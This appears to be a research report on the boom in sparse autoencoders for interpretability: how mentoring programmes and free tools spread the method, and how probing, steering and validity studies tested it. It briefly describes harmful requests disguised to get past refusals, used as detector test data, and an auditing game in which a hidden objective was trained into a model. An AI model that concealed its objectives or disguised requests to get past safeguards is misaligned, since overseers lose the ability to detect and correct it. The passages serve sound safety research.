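Together with the four in the table, that makes at least eleven papers. The other seven come from separate pages, not complete cohort lists, so the share for later cohorts is unknown. Nanda worked on six of the eleven. Lee Sharkey, a MATS mentor who had led Conjecture's 2022 report, is an author of two of the others. Nanda was therefore not the only mentor involved, though no one else appears as often.

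### A mentor states his preference

In February 2025 Nanda invited applications for the next summer's cohort and wrote that in earlier rounds he had been "predominantly interested" in SAE projects. He still liked SAEs and would supervise work on them, but he was less excited, thought they were "unlikely to be a silver bullet", and expected to spread his fellows over more topics. This is the plainest evidence of steering in the episode, because Nanda did the selecting himself. The number of SAE posts on LessWrong was already falling when he wrote this, and about a month later his team announced its own change of priorities.

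The invitation's list of topics began with models that reason at length before answering. For SAEs, Nanda now wanted work on whether they learn the right concepts, whether researchers' descriptions of latents are accurate, and whether SAEs beat good baselines at anything useful. He suspected that many descriptions were too general. After more than a year of heavy investment in SAEs, their most prominent mentor was still proposing that new fellows test the method's assumptions. He asked for a convincing case of concepts in superposition that a smaller set of separate concepts couldn't explain.

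### Lists of problems and a public replication

Nanda was publishing lists of projects before the boom. His "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", a series of posts from December 2022 and January 2023, grouped problems by topic and rated their difficulty so that beginners could choose one. The topics included small language models, how networks change during training, reinforcement learning, and superposition. The series began about two weeks after Conjecture's first report on SAEs, and SAEs were not its focus. If it influenced what people worked on, it spread them across many topics.

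The series taught newcomers to start from a small, well-defined problem that an expert had already judged worthwhile. Nanda's admission task for MATS had the same form. Applicants spent about ten hours, and at most sixteen, on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and then showed him their findings.

Nanda's post of October 2023 was much more specific. Within weeks of Anthropic's paper, he trained SAEs on a one-layer model of his own, confirmed the main result, and published the SAEs with code and a tutorial. Unlike an endorsement, the replication was evidence for the result, because he had trained new SAEs on a different model. It was not wholly independent, since he had previously worked on Anthropic's interpretability team and shared many of its assumptions. The post also made it easier for others to start working on SAEs. Readers would have downloaded the same files whether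 they found the replication persuasive or only convenient, and the later record does not distinguish the two groups.

### Free tools, many of them built by fellows

Joseph Bloom was a MATS fellow when he released his SAEs for GPT-2 Small, a few weeks into the cohort's main research period. SAELens, a free code library for training and loading SAEs, grew out of his work. In March 2024 he helped announce Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up a latent and read the passages that activate it. Fellows in that winter's cohort had organised a group session on the site.

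Before these tools existed, a researcher who wanted to study one latent had to collect millions of activations, train an SAE, check it for problems, and write software to display the results. With them, she could look up the latent on a web page. The later release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 made this possible for more capable models.

Tools also spread the large companies' methods. In January 2025, Anthropic described how it trained one SAE design but didn't include sample code. A MATS fellow then added the method to SAELens and recommended it to people who had given up on that design. Researchers with no contact at Anthropic could now use the method. Free libraries keep researchers on a topic in this way, by removing ordinary frustrations that might have made them try something else.

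ARENA, a course that teaches engineering skills for AI safety research, has played a similar part for people with less experience. Its interpretability material includes exercises on superposition and SAEs, and Callum McDougall, who wrote much of that material, had been one of Nanda's fellows in the summer of 2023. MATS's *Can Rager* profiles a fellow from the summer of 2024 who went from ARENA to SAE research. Rager, a physics graduate, came to language models through ARENA and another training programme, AI Safety Camp. He worked on tracing circuits and then joined MATS, where he and his collaborators launched SAEBench. Neuronpedia hosts SAEBench results for hundreds of public SAEs, which gives newcomers a ranking to improve on.

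### A newcomer with three months

Suppose a newcomer starts in January with three months, little money for computing and no publications. The ten-hour admission task has already pushed her towards a topic with working code, because she had too little time to build anything. Her mentor lectures on SAEs and mainly wants to supervise work on them. She has ten weeks for the main project, must hand in a research plan halfway through, and presents her results at the end. If she applies for the extension, as most fellows do, MATS will consider her mentor's endorsement, the grade on her plan and whether she has outside funding.

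With an SAE project, a researcher can load a trained SAE on the first day and have latents to look at by the end of the week. Other people have published SAEs for the same model and report the same standard measures of accuracy, so a modest improvement will show up clearly and reviewers will know how to interpret it. If she studied a network's weights instead, she would probably have to write her own training code, decide what counts as success, and explain to reviewers why they should care.

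She can take the SAE project while believing the other idea is better. Suppose she gives the SAE project a 60% chance of producing a paper in time and the alternative 20%, but thinks a paper on the alternative would be worth twice as much. The SAE project then has an expected value of 0.6 and the alternative 0.4, so she chooses SAEs. If she publishes her code, the next newcomer's odds with SAEs improve further. This invented example shows how sensible people can concentrate on a method that none of them thinks is best. The number of fellows on SAE projects is therefore weak evidence of how many believed in SAEs.

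Fellows who worked on SAEs and transcoders also tended to get more citations. According to figures MATS displayed in 2026, the three papers on these methods from the winter of 2023–24 had 131, 59 and 43 citations, while the six other papers on mechanistic interpretability had 48, 14, 12, 7, 2 and 2. Some of that gap may reflect quality, and papers on a crowded topic have more related papers to cite them. Fellows could not have known these totals when they chose their projects, but they could see which topic was attracting attention.

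### Which links the documents support

Several parts of this chain are on record. Nanda stated his preference, his training material covered SAEs, and fellows built many of the tools. When MATS asked fellows how they had arrived at their projects, the most common answer was that their mentor had shaped the research, while some mentors assigned a topic or offered a list. Fellows also worried about publications. At the end of the summer 2023 programme, 75% named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, and over 60% did so the following winter, more than named anything else. MATS suggested that the share fell because fellows concentrated on a publishable project instead of changing direction repeatedly. However, those surveys covered all fellows, not only the ones in interpretability.

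The shortage of computing power is a weaker explanation for fellows' choices, because MATS reimbursed their computing costs. It would have mattered more to students and independent researchers outside the programme. The largest gap in the record is motive, since no survey asked fellows whether they had picked SAEs because they found the evidence persuasive, because the tools were ready, or because their mentor liked the idea. The documents show what was on offer, but the reasons for accepting it are inferred.

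agarriga credits much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and to the number of "excitable young people" he was mentoring. This testimony comes from someone close to events, since agarriga is Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who began mentoring at MATS in the winter of 2023–24. But he also writes that he did not follow the excitement at its peak in 2024, and he gives Golden Gate Claude some of the credit.

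In the winter of 2023–24, Garriga-Alonso and Nanda had fellows in the same programme, and everyone had access to the same Anthropic paper. Nanda's two listed papers were on SAEs or transcoders. Garriga-Alonso was an author of three listed papers on interpretability. All three were about circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, and none used SAEs. If the laboratories' results alone had drawn people to SAEs, his fellows should have been drawn to them too. Some of the difference probably comes from who applied to whom, since fellows apply to particular mentors. Even so, the mentor seems to have had a considerable influence on the choice of topic.

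### Would researchers have converged anyway?

The field would probably have concentrated on SAEs to some extent even if Nanda had never mentored anyone. The strongest reason to think so is that SAEs also attracted people with no visible connection to MATS. Results from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with the public tools, were apparently enough to attract the academic language researchers who arrived later.

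The timing is harder to explain that way. SAE posts on LessWrong doubled in the first quarter of 2024, before any of the three companies had announced SAEs for a large model. By then, people had the two papers from autumn 2023, Nanda's replication, Bloom's SAEs and a cohort of fellows at work. Anthropic's October paper might account for the rise by itself, but a paper about a one-layer model seems unlikely to have drawn so fast a response without someone to organise the follow-up. The forum's SAE posts peaked in July 2024, in the summer of the next MATS cohort, the largest up to that point. That may be a coincidence, since Google DeepMind released work the same month. Comparing the names on the posts with MATS's lists of fellows would help settle the question.

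Most likely, the laboratories supplied the idea and the prestige, while mentors and tools made the response faster and more concentrated. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues is an exception, because it came out of MATS and appeared before Anthropic's, so the programme helped create the evidence that later drew people in.

It is also unclear what SAE work displaced. When fellows were asked what they would have done that winter without MATS, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said alignment research with one, 21% said unrelated work at a technology company, and 13% said classes. These figures again cover fellows on every topic, but they suggest that many would otherwise have done something outside AI safety.

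### The same route carried doubt

Fellows also produced some of the leading critical work. Joshua Engels, a MATS fellow, and Nanda co-wrote the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues that tested SAEs against simpler methods and became one of the most cited reasons for scepticism. SAEBench began in the summer of 2024, less than a year after Anthropic's paper and before the number of forum posts started to fall. Of the seven later papers in the tally, five measure or test SAEs and two propose new designs, so the programme did more than pass on enthusiasm.

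Many of the same people promoted and criticized SAEs, so their criticisms are as hard to count as separate judgments as their earlier endorsements were. Nanda helped to spread SAEs, co-wrote the critical paper, told applicants in February 2025 that he was less excited about them, and led the team that stepped back from them in March. A fellow who left the topic that spring may have been responding to the experiments or to a change in what her mentor wanted. Nanda's new invitation, to work on reasoning models, worked much as the old ones had. It listed small models that a newcomer could run, along with datasets and experiments to try. One reader replied that almost anyone could get started on them, and that doing so under Nanda would probably lead to a high-quality paper.

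## Experiments that tested whether the method works

Fellows and their mentors backed their doubts about SAEs with experiments, and researchers outside the original push for SAEs ran others. Some experiments tested usefulness by comparing SAEs with simpler methods on a practical task. Others tested validity, meaning whether an SAE's latents correspond to anything the model has learned. A method can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Latents that describe a model accurately might still be worse than a simpler method at catching harmful requests, and a latent that changes a model's behaviour might not match any concept the model uses.

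### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs were useful for detecting harmful intent in what users ask a chatbot. They chose this task because people outside interpretability cared about it and SAEs might have an advantage. They evaluated the detectors on out-of-distribution examples, which differ in kind from the training data. A linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it may learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. The team expected a probe limited to a few SAE latents to rely on the most important concepts and therefore generalize better.

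The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, which has 9 billion parameters. The 4,046 training examples combined a public collection of harmful requests with a collection of ordinary instructions. The team disguised some of the harmful requests to get past a model's refusals. It also placed harmful-looking text inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in a passage, so that a detector could not succeed by reacting to alarming words. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other collections and used disguises and innocent tasks absent from the training data.

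Smith and colleagues scored each detector by its AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that it rates a randomly chosen harmful example above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 out of distribution. Probes that used a single latent did much worse and failed to fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe out of distribution, where the team had predicted it would do better.

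The researchers then looked for ways their tests had been unfair to SAEs. Google had trained the published SAEs on ordinary text, not on the model's replies in conversation. Training new SAEs on conversations helped, as did training the published SAEs further on a little conversation data, but this closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

Another experiment checked whether SAEs lose information. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. This lowered the probe's AUC by about 0.002 on new examples similar to its training data. Out of distribution, it lowered the AUC by 0.048, or by 0.039 if the SAE had been trained on conversations. The SAE apparently failed to reconstruct some information that matters mainly out of distribution.

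The design favoured the linear probe in one respect. Early on, a latent that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two collections, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this clue and similar ones before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited from data that the SAE had helped to clean. The probe's near-perfect score also left SAEs little room to do better. Smith and colleagues would still have been encouraged if SAEs had come close to that score in a different way.

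They offered several explanations and suspected a mix of them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some, which better training might fix. It may also represent misleading clues as cleanly as real ones, so a probe with only a few latents would not favor the real ones.

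### The same question on 113 datasets

Two members of Smith's team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the broader study by Kantamneni and colleagues. The study covered 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Kantamneni's team ran most of the experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main ones on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

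The procedure imitates how someone would choose a classifier in practice, by training several kinds and using the one that does best on held-out examples. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with five standard methods, including logistic regression, a common way to train a linear probe, and measured the best one on separate test data. They then added SAE probes to the options and repeated the process. If SAEs contribute something that the other methods lack, the score should rise. Choosing on held-out examples also prevents researchers from inflating the result by trying many SAEs and reporting the one with the best test score.

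With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly, so some of the SAE probes that looked best on the held-back examples must have done worse on the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues found this unsurprising, since an SAE has little to add when clean data are plentiful, so they made the conditions harder. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels at random. None of these changes gave SAEs a meaningful advantage on average. For eight tasks they also changed the test examples, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often generalized worse to the changed examples than logistic regression did.

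One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A language model had described the most relevant latent as identifying mentions of living rooms, and the latent scored an AUC of 0.99 on English text. It scored 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all, so it was closer to a detector for two English words than for the concept in its description.

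Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why their result differed from that of Anthropic researchers, who in October 2024 had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biological misuse. The Anthropic probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni's team had looked only at the final token. When the team copied Anthropic's approach on 60 of its datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% when they read one token. But the baselines still read only one token. After the team built a simple baseline probe that could also weigh information from the whole prompt, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

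Gallifant, Chen and others (2025) found that SAE classifiers outperformed probes on safety-related datasets, though again the probes read only a single token. Lamsiyah and colleagues compared the two studies and concluded that the choice of baseline matters. They don't attribute the whole disagreement to it, because that would require studies with matching models, data and ways of choosing latents.

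More than a year of work on better SAE designs made little measurable difference to probing. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing scores, too small to distinguish from chance.

### Marks's objection and DeepMind's answer

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought that people were drawing the wrong lesson from the DeepMind experiment. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts, a probe that used only a few of its latents might have no advantage. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He thought this might have been true but saw no strong reason to expect it, and the idea isn't specific to SAEs. The negative result might therefore show a limit of interpretability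 on that task, whichever method supplies the concepts.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that the probing result was not decisive on its own, as the announcement had said. They added that researchers kept finding defects in the latents, and that the few successes seemed contrived or limited to discovery. They also thought the size of the gap counted against SAEs. A score slightly below the linear probe's would have been acceptable, but a large gap implied that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept inside the model or because the SAEs were poor. The team disagreed about how much weight to give the result.

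Marks's objection is strong against the probes that used a few latents. It does not apply to the experiment on reconstructions. That probe could use every number in the reconstructed activations and still lost accuracy out of distribution, so the SAE itself had lost information. Marks accepted that poor reconstruction and blurred latents should lower people's opinion of SAEs specifically, at least if they had expected better.

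Marks proposed a different kind of test, in which a person reads the descriptions of the latents and removes those that ought to be irrelevant to the task. He and his co-authors had done this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), with a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They removed the latents that seemed to be about gender, without any data that separated gender from profession. Marks later acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also works well, so the task was easier than he had thought.

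Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar with a language model in place of the person. On three of the tasks with changed test examples, they asked the model to rank eight latents by relevance and then dropped the less relevant ones. This raised the out-of-distribution AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. On the third, they concluded that the probe needed all eight latents. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the change in examples, which suggests, though from only three tasks, that misleading latents were not the main problem.

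Another commenter pointed out that the labels in such datasets reflect the human idea of harmful intent, whereas an SAE might have found the model's own slightly different version, which is the one needed to predict what the model will do. The commenter suggested testing whether latents can predict the model's behaviour, for example whether it will refuse a request when it has read only part of it. That seems a fairer test of what SAEs are for, and neither probing study ran it.

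### Steering and unlearning

To be useful for steering, a latent has to change what the model does as well as match a label. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods at two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The 500 concepts for each layer came from the published descriptions of SAE latents, so every concept had a candidate latent. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained it.

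In the detection half of the benchmark, each method had to identify the passages that contained the concept. In the steering half, the model answered an ordinary instruction while a method steered it to include the concept in its answer. A language model judge scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. For example, scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5.

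| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method that learns detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
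| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Difference in means is a crude method that averages activations on text with the concept and on text without it, then takes the difference between the two averages as the concept's direction. For steering, prompting meant that a language model wrote an instruction telling the smaller model to include the concept.

A single answer's overall score is either 0 or at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one in six SAE-steered answers scored above 0. With prompting, at least 44% did. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered even worse than SAEs, so a direction that detects a concept well may work poorly for producing it.

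The SAEs did poorly partly because of their latents' published descriptions. When Wu and colleagues ignored these and used the labelled examples to pick the best latent for each concept, the SAEs' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the descriptions tended to capture individual words and miss more abstract concepts, and they expected that better descriptions might help. The detection test was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored close to the best methods.

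Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, examined descriptions of latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts by topic. For each latent in SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, they measured how often it was active in a post and found the tag that this activity predicted best. They dropped latents that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, then kept at most the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and tag from each of eleven forums. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each pair.

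On several forums, steering with these latents worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. This was a large improvement for SAEs, which had scored about 0.17 on the 9B model, compared with about 0.6 for LoRA. Prompting stayed ahead. However, Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's scores from AxBench and did not run it on the new tags. Prompting did better on the new tags than on the old descriptions, perhaps because the tags were simpler, and LoRA might have done better too.

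The two studies also tested different things. Jørgensen and Hansen chose latents that matched a tag well and showed that some latents steer well when described correctly. Steering towards a chosen concept also requires the SAE to have a good latent for that concept. Because they selected latents this way, their results give little evidence of how often it does. They regard this kind of steering as "controlled damage" to a model and less useful in products than in research. In research it can confirm a description, since a latent that makes the model talk about baseball is probably about baseball. Matching latents to tags was usually enough to find ones that steered, and the extra filter for effects on output helped only a little.

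The simpler method also did better in a 2026 benchmark by Lamsiyah and colleagues on controlling the language of a model's answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, difference in means scored 84.5 on the original activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The two versions used different layers, so the gap may not come entirely from the SAE.

Unlearning means trying to remove particular knowledge from a model. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to suppress knowledge relevant to biological weapons by fixing the values of related latents. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, this worked less well than the baselines. SAEBench now includes the set-up as one of its tests, so later SAEs can be compared on it. Karvonen and others had more success in a 2024 case study, where they tried to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, in its code. Removing SAE latents did this better than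 the baselines when labelled data were scarce. Smith and colleagues saw it as a narrow success, because a regular expression is a simple concept that an SAE probably captures easily.

### Good scores from random components

Researchers ran validity tests because an SAE could score well on reconstruction accuracy and auto-interpretability even if the scores did not reflect what the model had learned. One way to check is to run the same measurements on a model that has learned nothing, as researchers did in 2018 for an earlier family of explanation methods.

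Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The randomized models had learned nothing and could not predict text. For each SAE, the researchers had a language model describe 100 latents, then use each description to judge which passages had the right tokens marked.

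In small models, the trained version scored higher than the randomised one, which fits with Bricken and colleagues' finding in 2023 that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. That result did not carry over to larger models, and in the largest the scores for the two versions overlapped. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the measure does detect some kinds of failure.

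A random network can score well on auto-interpretability because it still treats the same word in much the same way each time. A latent that is active only on the word "bridge" is easy to describe, and the description predicts its activity accurately. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. In trained models, but not in randomised ones, latents spread over more tokens in deeper layers, as one would expect if those layers handle more abstract concepts. Training therefore adds something that an SAE can find, but the average auto-interpretability score does not measure it.

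Smith and colleagues described another way the average can mislead. Most of an SAE's latents could each respond to one specific pair of words, while a few uninterpretable latents are always active and do nearly all the reconstruction. The average score would be excellent because the word-pair latents vastly outnumber the others. The team therefore recommends also weighting each latent by how often it is active.

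In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with versions whose parts they had restricted. One version kept every decoder direction at its random starting value. Another kept the encoder random, so that chance largely determined which contexts activated a latent. A third, the "soft-frozen" version, let each decoder direction move, but only as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

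In the paper's headline figures, restricted versions scored close to fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts, though only the soft-frozen version did that well on editing. In the editing test, a researcher changes latent values so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that good scores on these standard measures don't guarantee that an SAE has learned meaningful concepts.

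The best of these versions, the soft-frozen one, was less restricted than the word "random" suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions to a given target has a similarity of only about 0.1, so a soft-frozen latent could still learn a great deal. The fully frozen versions were weaker on some measures. In one comparison, the trained SAE explained 85% of the variation in the activations, the soft-frozen version 79%, and the frozen-decoder and frozen-encoder versions 58% and 60%. On fact editing, frozen decoders scored 0.57 to 0.62, while trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74.

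On probing, by contrast, even a fully frozen decoder matched a trained SAE at 0.70 in one comparison. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents, since a few out of tens of thousands will match almost any concept by chance. Single-latent probing scores are therefore the weakest evidence of whether an SAE has learned anything, while reconstruction and editing scores still differ visibly between trained and fully frozen versions.

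### Recovering known features, and getting the same answer twice

Artificial data allow a more direct test, because the researcher knows which directions the method should find. Korznikov and colleagues hid 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Conjecture's first report had used only twice as many directions as dimensions, which makes recovery much easier. When every direction was equally common, OpenAI's fixed-number design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data.

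The researchers then made the data more realistic by letting some directions appear about once in 16 samples and others about once in 300,000. In this test, three of the designs recovered 7–9% of the directions and TopK recovered 43%. The directions that SAEs found were nearly all among the most common, which matters for safety work because the concepts of most interest may be rare. TopK's success in the first case also means that some of the failure came from particular designs and was avoidable.

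TopK had an advantage because it was given the number of active directions. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a separate experiment with 128 hidden directions, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 latents active and 23.4% when it kept 50. With a real language model, nobody knows the right number. Makers of SAEs usually choose it by balancing accuracy against readability, so a wrong choice is hard to detect when the reconstruction is good.

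Without a list of true concepts, researchers can still check whether different SAEs learn the same latents. Conjecture's researchers did this in 2022 with dictionaries of different sizes. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data from different random starting points and reported that they learned different latents. If the result depends on the starting point, at least some latents reflect chance in training. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), whose co-authors include Nanda and Sharkey, concluded that SAEs do not find "canonical units of analysis", meaning a single correct set of basic pieces.

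Latents can be useful despite both findings, just as two maps that divide a city into different districts can both help a visitor, though neither set of boundaries is a discovery about the city. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a latent may recur in many SAEs and still have a wrong description, so agreement between SAEs would not settle what their latents mean.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

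Most of the weak results on the usefulness of SAEs come from tasks where the researcher already knew the concept. Peng and others (2025) defended SAEs on this basis, arguing that people should use them to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. The DeepMind team and Lamsiyah and colleagues later gave much the same advice.

Even the critical studies include such discoveries. The question-mark latent exposed a flaw in DeepMind's data that the team might otherwise have missed. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical judgements. Many of the disputed sentences did look ungrammatical. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote disagreed with the dataset's labels on about 25% of them. On that 25%, the single latent beat a logistic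 regression trained on the original labels. In another dataset, a punctuation latent revealed that AI-written text was more likely to end in a full stop, a clue unrelated to what the dataset was meant to test.

In both cases, Kantamneni's team later reached the same conclusion with an ordinary linear probe by looking at the text that activated it most strongly. They still saw some advantages for SAEs. A probe gives a single direction that mixes everything useful for the task, while an SAE offers several separate latents to inspect, many of which already have descriptions online.

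Marks and others (2025) tested discovery more directly with an auditing game. They trained a hidden objective into a language model and asked teams of auditors to find it. Smith and colleagues counted the game among the "signs of life" for SAEs. But Marks later said that semantic search, which finds training documents by their meaning, had been a good baseline in the same game. He concluded that understanding a model's training data without interpretability is easier than he had realised. This weakens the game as evidence for SAEs, though an auditor without access to the training data could not search it this way.

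Marks attributed perhaps only 35% of interpretability's value to discovering the unexpected. He thought most of the rest lay in cases where people know what they want to detect but cannot collect examples that isolate it. For instance, it may be hard to build a dataset that separates a model reporting what it believes from a model reporting what it thinks the user believes. An SAE might help there because it needs no labels. One reader doubted that such cases would be common, since people could put a lot of effort into making the data instead. Marks's professions experiment tested one, and deleting gendered words worked as well as the SAE method.

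### What the tests support together

For a known concept with labelled examples, the evidence against choosing an SAE first is strong. The two main probing studies share researchers, so they count for less than two independent results, but AxBench, from a mostly Stanford team using different methods, also found that SAEs did worse than simple baselines at detection. The later reply narrowed the gap in steering, though SAEs still did not beat prompting. Better descriptions seem to matter a good deal for steering, and judging SAEs only by AxBench's scores would underrate the best latents.

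The validity tests weaken the early case for SAEs more than they discredit the method itself. Much of the early confidence rested on good reconstructions and convincing descriptions, but random networks or partly random dictionaries can produce both. These results don't show that trained SAEs find nothing. Latents in trained models become more complex in deeper layers, and trained SAEs reconstruct activations and edit facts better than fully frozen ones. The evidence is strongest against the hope that SAEs would give a complete and unique list of concepts, because they miss most rare features even in artificial data and learn different features when trained twice.

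Discovery is the best-supported use of SAEs but also the least tested. SAEs have revealed real flaws in datasets, but a simpler method later did about as well in the cases researchers followed up. Nearly all the measured comparisons used open models with at most 9 billion parameters and SAE designs from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what a company could learn from much larger dictionaries trained on its own current model. One member of the DeepMind team now puts SAEs in the same category as clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups that no one assumes are the true ones. Marks largely agreed and said he had always treated them that way. He added that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model had good reason to be disappointed.

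## What the boom cost and what is still in use

The boom used computing power and researchers' time, and it may have held back other work. It also produced tools, some of which people still use. The amount of computing is the easiest of these to establish, because one company published it.

### Computing power and storage

For *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), ten people at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 SAEs on Gemma 2, or more than 2,000 counting versions of each with different numbers of active latents. They used over 20% as much computing power as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and saved about 20 pebibytes (22 million gigabytes) of activations.

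At one place in a layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, each token produces 3,584 four-byte numbers, so eight billion tokens fill about 100 tebibytes. The team recorded three places in each of 42 layers, which accounts for the storage figure. The team calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as running the model once more to regenerate them. Storing them also let the researchers retrain an SAE whenever they wanted a different sparsity.

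A single SAE cost much less. One with 131,000 latents processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU chips, so eight billion tokens would take about a day. But it has about 940 million weights to learn, compared with 3,585 for a linear probe on the same activations. A university group could probably afford a few SAEs of this size but not a set for every layer of a model, which is why Lieberum and colleagues released theirs.

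Training Gemma Scope took a fifth of GPT-3's compute, a modest amount for Google by 2024, when the leading models took many times more than GPT-3 had. Because Google released the SAEs, critics could test them without using that much compute to train their own. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main probing experiments on Gemma Scope's SAEs, Smith's team used them for its work on harmful requests, and both groups found that SAEs did worse than probes.

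Much of the cost came from trying to cover every kind of text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on medical text alone, using 49 million tokens, compared with 4 to 16 billion for Gemma Scope. They report that their SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variation in the activations than Gemma Scope's did at the same sparsity. All three work at Parsed, a London company, and their result covers only one narrow use, in which a medical SAE should do well. If it holds in other fields, a group studying a single subject could train SAEs with about a hundredth of the data.

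Gemma Scope is part of the total. Anthropic and OpenAI trained SAEs on their own models, another group built a similar suite, Llama Scope, for Meta's Llama 3.1, and Google later produced a second, broader Gemma Scope.

### Researcher time

No public record shows how many hours researchers spent on SAEs, so this estimate multiplies the number of studies by the average number of authors and the time each author spent. The low case uses the 138 studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues collected, which is a minimum because their survey leaves so much out. The high case doubles that number. Five SAE papers discussed in this section have 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 authors, about four on average. The main project at MATS lasted ten weeks, so the time per author ranges from somewhat less than that, because some authors only advise, to four months.

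| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Studies, 2023 to October 2026 | 138 | 276 |
| Authors per study | 4 | 5 |
| Months of full-time work per author | 1.5 | 4 |
| **Person-years** | **about 70** | **about 460** |

For only the 72 studies that the survey dates to 2025 or earlier, the estimate is about 36 to 240 person-years. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of months each author spent, which nobody has measured.

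MATS estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers in early 2024, which would make roughly 1,500 researcher-years from 2023 through 2025. SAE work up to 2025 would equal between 2% and 16% of that. AI safety researchers spent a smaller share of their own time on SAEs, since many SAE authors were academics outside the 500. The share within mechanistic interpretability was certainly much higher, because it is a small part of AI safety.

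### How late the strong tests came

In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies in which SAEs had failed to help with a downstream task. One was the unlearning experiment by Farrell, Lau and Conmy, and the other was Chaudhary and Geiger's *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (September 2024).

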